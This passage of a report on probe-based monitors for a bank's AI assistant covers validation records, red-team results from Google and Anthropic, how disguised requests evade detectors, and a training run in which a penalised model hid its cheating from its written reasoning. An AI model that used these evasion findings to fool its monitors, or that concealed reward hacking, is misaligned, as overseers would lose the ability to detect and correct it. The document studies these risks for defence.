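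Keeping the text is a problem when a monitor looks for personal data, because the log would collect the data the filter was meant to keep out. The bank could mask the data before storing the message, but then it could no longer repeat the original calculation. One compromise is to encrypt a small sample of full messages and delete them after a short period, keeping only scores and masked text for the rest. The AI Act will require high-risk systems to produce automatic logs, and companies using those systems must keep the logs for at least six months. It does not require them to keep activations or feature labels.

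These records don't show whether the monitor was right, so the bank also needs to record what the reviewer decided about each alarm and the results for a random sample of conversations that raised no alarm.

### A validation file for one monitor

The following file is for an invented monitor that checks whether a bank's assistant gives investment advice without a licence. The bank hosts the assistant's model itself, and all the figures are invented.

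| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Flag replies that recommend buying, selling or holding a specific investment |
| Not covered | Biased but general statements; advice spread over several replies |
| Response to an alarm | Hold the reply for a second check by a language model, then by an employee |
| If the monitor is unavailable | Send the reply and log it for a later check |
| Owner and validator | Owned by the assistant team; tested by the model risk group, which did not build it |
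| Language model | Name, hash of the weights, numerical precision, serving software, prompt format and standing instructions |
| Probe | Linear, layer 31, highest average over ten tokens; hash of the weights; version of the training data |
| Stored test sets | 6,000 harmless conversations in halves A and B, 400 hard negatives and 300 breaches; only the model risk group can edit them |
| Threshold | 2.41, a score that 20 of the 3,000 conversations in half A exceed; supports a rate below 1% with 95% confidence |
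| False alarms in half B | 23 of 3,000 (0.8%) |
| False alarms by language | English 14 of 2,500 (0.6%); Polish 9 of 500 (1.8%) |
| False alarms on hard negatives | 24 of 400 (6%) |
| Breaches detected | 213 of 300 (71%; 95% interval 65% to 76%) |
| Alternative tested | Text classifier trained on the same examples: 66% detected at the same false-positive rate |
| Open problem | Polish conversations flagged about three times as often; more Polish training examples due in February |
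| Tests repeated | Before any change to the items under "Language model" or "Probe", and every three months |

The threshold is set using half A and tested on half B. The "Language model" entry includes the prompt format and standing instructions because changing either one can change the activations even when the weights stay the same.

In January, the bank tests a new version of the language model before releasing it and adds the results to the file.

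| Test | Old model | New model, old threshold | New model, new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| False alarms in half B | 23 (0.8%) | 96 (3.2%) | 21 (0.7%) |
| False alarms on hard negatives | 24 (6%) | 88 (22%) | 46 (11.5%) |
| Breaches detected | 213 (71%) | 246 (82%) | 204 (68%) |

The new threshold fixes the overall rate, but the monitor now flags almost twice as many hard negatives as it did with the old model. Many of these are replies in which the assistant properly declines to give advice. The model risk group approves the update on the condition that the second check clears at least 80% of the flagged hard negatives before the release and the assistant team retrains the probe on the new model's activations within 30 days. The file includes both conditions, the name of the person who approved them, and the old probe and threshold, which the bank will need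 if it has to return to the previous model.

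## How far monitors hold up against people trying to evade them

A monitor's validation file contains traffic mostly from people who weren't trying to evade it. An attacker can change what they write until the alarms stop, so the detection rate in the file probably overstates how often the monitor would catch the people a bank worries about most.

### Who might try, and what they can see

| Who | What they might want | What they can see or change |
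|---|---|---|
| A fraudster using the bank's assistant | A payment or account details belonging to someone else | Their own messages, the replies, and whether the software blocks them |
| The author of instructions planted in an invoice or email | A payment to their own account | Usually only whether the money arrives |
| An employee | To hide a breach of policy, or to help an outsider | Possibly the threshold, the logs and the review queue |
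| A compromised supplier | Access to data or payments at many companies | Possibly the model, the probe or the software that runs them |

The fraudster sees little of the monitor but can try again and learn from each refusal. The employee and the supplier may not need to fool the monitor, because they could raise its threshold or tamper with the stored prompts used to set it. A bank needs ordinary security controls against them, such as requiring a second person to approve changes to the monitor. The red-team tests below don't cover either case.

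The model being monitored might also evade the monitor, if its training encouraged this. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) treats this as a separate problem from misuse by users. Testing a monitor against users doesn't show whether it would hold up against the model.

### What Google and Anthropic measured

Kramár and colleagues at Google write that their techniques "do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive adversarial attacks", meaning attacks adjusted to the defence. They cite other work arguing that a significant reduction may be impossible.

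The team's own figures show how much disguising a request can affect detection. They tested each detector on plain requests for help with cyberattacks, requests combined with publicly known jailbreaks, and newly disguised requests. For the last group, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each request once, and an automated check confirmed that the rewritten version still drew a harmful answer.

| Detector | Plain attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | New disguises missed | Harmless security questions flagged |
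|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling-window probe | 8.6% | 2.4% | 42.5% | 6.7% |
| Same probe, using the highest-scoring token | 8.1% | 3.6% | 23.0% | 12.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the text | 8.6% | 8.7% | 20.7% | 14.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, reading the text | 16.0% | 10.6% | 33.9% | 6.7% |

The rolling-window probe caught nearly all the known jailbreaks but missed more than 40% of those that used new disguises, so a good score on old attacks is weak evidence about new ones. Pro, which read the text instead, also missed a third of the newly disguised attacks.

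Some detectors caught more of the disguised requests, but they also tended to raise more false alarms. One probe missed only 3.9% of the disguised requests but flagged 44% of long harmless prompts. These results may also overstate how well the detectors work, because the attacking model had one try at each request and no feedback. Kramár and colleagues first built a more complicated attacker that learned from its failures, but found it no better than the single rewrite, though a patient person might do better than either.

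Anthropic's results look far stronger. Cunningham and colleagues offered bounties to people who could get past the company's safeguards and obtain detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system, which combines a probe with a text classifier. None found an attack that got answers to all eight questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

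They did find one "high-risk vulnerability", an attack that reached that level of detail on more than five questions. It took 30 hours to discover. The table compares the final system with its three predecessors.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate text classifiers for input and output | 695,000 | 13 | 19 |
| One exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 9 |
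| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 9 |
| Probe, then a larger exchange classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 5 |

The final system has the lowest rate, but testers found only one vulnerability in it, which is too few to establish that it is the most robust. If it were as vulnerable as the system above it in the table, the chance of testers finding at most one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts would be about 48%. If it were as vulnerable as the first system, the chance would be about 12%. Experts working outside the bounty programme, with automated tools and a lot of effort, found attacks on the third system that worked consistently on most of their target questions. Cunningham and colleagues do not report a similar expert attack on the final system.

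### Why the two results differ

Google counted every harmful request that a detector missed, and most of its detectors were a probe or a language model working alone. Anthropic instead counted strategies that worked on most of a set of questions against a complete system. To succeed, an attacker had to get Claude to answer, either keep the probe's score low or get past the second classifier, and receive an answer detailed enough to be useful.

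Some attacks that get past the classifiers fail that last requirement because they degrade the model's answers. Cunningham and colleagues applied two attacks on the first system to a test of graduate-level science questions. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one attack and to 32% with the other. An attack that evades the monitor but garbles the answer counts as a miss by the monitor in Google's kind of test, but may count as a failure for the attacker in Anthropic's.

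The monitors also differed in what they read and what they had to detect. Google's read only the request, while Anthropic's probe keeps scoring as Claude writes, so it can still catch a disguised request if the reply is openly harmful. Requests for help with cyberattacks closely resemble ordinary security work, which makes them hard to flag without annoying legitimate users.

Anthropic's test of a probe by itself is closer to Google's. The best probe missed roughly 1.4% of attacks in about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier red-teaming, similar to the 2.4% of known jailbreaks that Google's probe missed. The attackers had been working against other defences, so this test does not show how the probe would do against someone adapting to it.

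Google's measure is more relevant to a bank's payments, because a fraudster needs only one payment to go through, whereas a person trying to build a weapon needs many correct answers. Anthropic's rate of five per million attempts would not count an attack that obtained one answer out of eight, so it is not the chance that a given harmful request succeeds.

### Why combining checks helps

A probe and a text classifier are more useful together if they miss different attacks. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of their probe and a small text classifier were less correlated than those of two text classifiers, even though all were trained on similar data. Combining the probe with the small classifier let fewer recorded attacks through than combining two text classifiers, and used less compute. The team chose the weights for each pair on the test data, which inflates the results for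 all the combinations, but equal weights worked almost as well for the probe and the small classifier.

An earlier paper, *Activation Monitoring*, reports that the errors of probes and text classifiers were uncorrelated. It also found that probes were more robust than text classifiers whatever level of access the attacker had. Google's figures also show the two methods failing on different inputs, since the rolling-window probe was better than Flash on known jailbreaks but much worse on new disguises.

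The benefit depends on how the software combines the verdicts. Suppose the probe misses 42.5% of disguised attacks, Flash misses 20.7%, and their errors are independent.

| Rule | Disguised attacks missed | Harmless security questions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm if either check objects | 9% | 20% |
| Alarm only if both object | 54% | 1% |

Under the second rule, an attacker has to fool only one of the two checks. A cascade that stops after a low probe score has the same weakness, so the threshold for escalation needs to be much lower than the threshold for blocking. For the few actions that could cause serious losses, such as large payments to new payees, a bank can run both checks every time.

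Text checks rented from a vendor can also fail because the provider blocks the request, which does not happen with a bank's own probe. Hollinsworth and colleagues ran into this in their agent tests and counted each block or refusal as the highest possible suspicion score. A bank should do something similar for payments, because treating a missing verdict as approval would let through some of the most suspicious cases.

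### Training a model against its own monitor

If a company uses its monitor in training, by penalising the model whenever the probe raises an alarm, the model can learn to avoid the penalty without changing its behaviour.

Suppose an activation has only two numbers. The first drives a harmful behaviour, and the second merely tends to accompany it. The probe adds them to get a score $z$, and the penalty is

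$$\max(0,\; 1+z)$$

which is zero once $z$ falls to −1. If the numbers start at 2 and 1, the score is 3 and the penalty is 4. Training could lower the first number to −2, which would stop the behaviour. It could also lower the second to −3, which would leave the behaviour intact. Both changes bring the score to −1 and remove the penalty, so nothing in the penalty favours the honest solution.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) used this form of penalty on two small models that complied with harmful requests. When the probe stayed fixed, the models' activations moved to the side it classified as harmless, and the penalty fell to zero. The models still gave harmful answers, and their harmfulness score stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1.

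The results were much better when the researchers kept updating the probe on the changing model's activations. In the two-number example, updating the probe would shift weight to the first number once the second no longer accompanied the behaviour. Harmful answers became much less common. In a separate experiment on honesty, Qwen3 14B's score rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe. New probes trained from scratch could still detect harmfulness and dishonesty about as well as before.

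This is evidence against a blanket rule against ever training on a monitor's signal. But the method is far from ready for use in a bank's assistant. The models trained against harmfulness probes almost never refused openly, and many of their replies to harmful requests were garbled. The paper also cautions that attacks designed specifically against activation-based defences can succeed.

Google accidentally ran into a related problem in written reasoning rather than activations. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning. The run was small and not part of any production model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the results, which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

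During training with a penalty on the model's reasoning, words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of cheating that the model never mentioned in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the signs in the solutions track the number of cheats, the number of unmentioned cheats roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run without the penalty, the model mentioned its cheating about as often at the end as at the start.

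This result shows that a monitor can raise fewer alarms while the problem gets worse. A probe might still have caught some of the unmentioned cheating, since the activations may have contained information about it.

OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* found that adding a monitor of written reasoning to the training reward could produce more capable and better-aligned agents when the training pressure was low. But penalising only the answer may not fully protect the reasoning. In the simple environments of *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, penalising a model for mentioning something in its answer also removed it from the reasoning, even when it was relevant to the task.

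A bank can create the same pressure unintentionally, for example by fine-tuning its assistant only on replies that raised no alarm, or by choosing the model version that raises the fewest alarms. It should have people read a sample of replies to judge new versions, and keep at least one probe out of the model's training and selection. If it does train against a probe, it should fit a new probe to the finished model and use that one for monitoring.

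### Defences that a company can add

Attackers learn faster when they can see how close they came, so the software shouldn't reveal the probe's score, its threshold or which words caused an alarm. A customer whose request is blocked by mistake still needs an explanation and a way to reach an employee, but neither requires those details. Secrecy only slows attackers down, because they can still learn from which requests are blocked. A bank that uses an open-weight model must also assume that attackers can download the same model.

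Limiting repeated attempts makes that learning much slower. Anthropic's testers averaged about 114 attempts an hour and needed 30 hours to find the one serious vulnerability, which is about 3,400 attempts at that average rate. A customer limited to 50 messages a day would need more than two months to make that many.

Reviewing accounts rather than single messages also makes a monitor that misses many attempts much more effective. Suppose a fraudster makes ten disguised attempts in a month, and the monitor has a 57.5% chance of catching each one, the rate Google's rolling-window probe achieved. If the bank reviews any account with three or more alarms in a month, and the errors are independent, it will review the fraudster's account 98% of the time. An honest customer who has ten conversations a month, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm, would be reviewed about once in 8,800 months.

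Some attempts may succeed before the review, and the rule widens differences in error rates between groups of users. For the Polish speakers in the earlier example, whose false-positive rate was 5.5%, the chance of a review is about one in 67, or 130 times as high. The bank should therefore have an employee look at the account before restricting it. Alarms from planted instructions need to be counted differently, because the person who wrote the instructions may have no account. The bank can group those alarms by the sender or website that supplied the document.

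Google likewise lists account enforcement, monitoring after launch and a trusted-access programme among its safeguards for Gemini 4 Argon. A bank has an advantage over most chatbot providers in account enforcement because it has already checked its customers' identities and can make it harder for someone it has removed to return under another name.

The most dependable protection is a limit on the agent's actions that applies whatever the monitor's score. If the monitor misses 42.5% of attempts and the agent can send £10,000 to a new payee, each attempt costs the bank £4,250 on average. Halving the miss rate would halve that loss, while lowering the cap to £500 would cut it to about £213 with the same monitor. The cap has to be in the payment system, where neither the model nor anything it reads can change it. It should limit the daily total as well as each payment, or an attacker could ask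 for many small payments.
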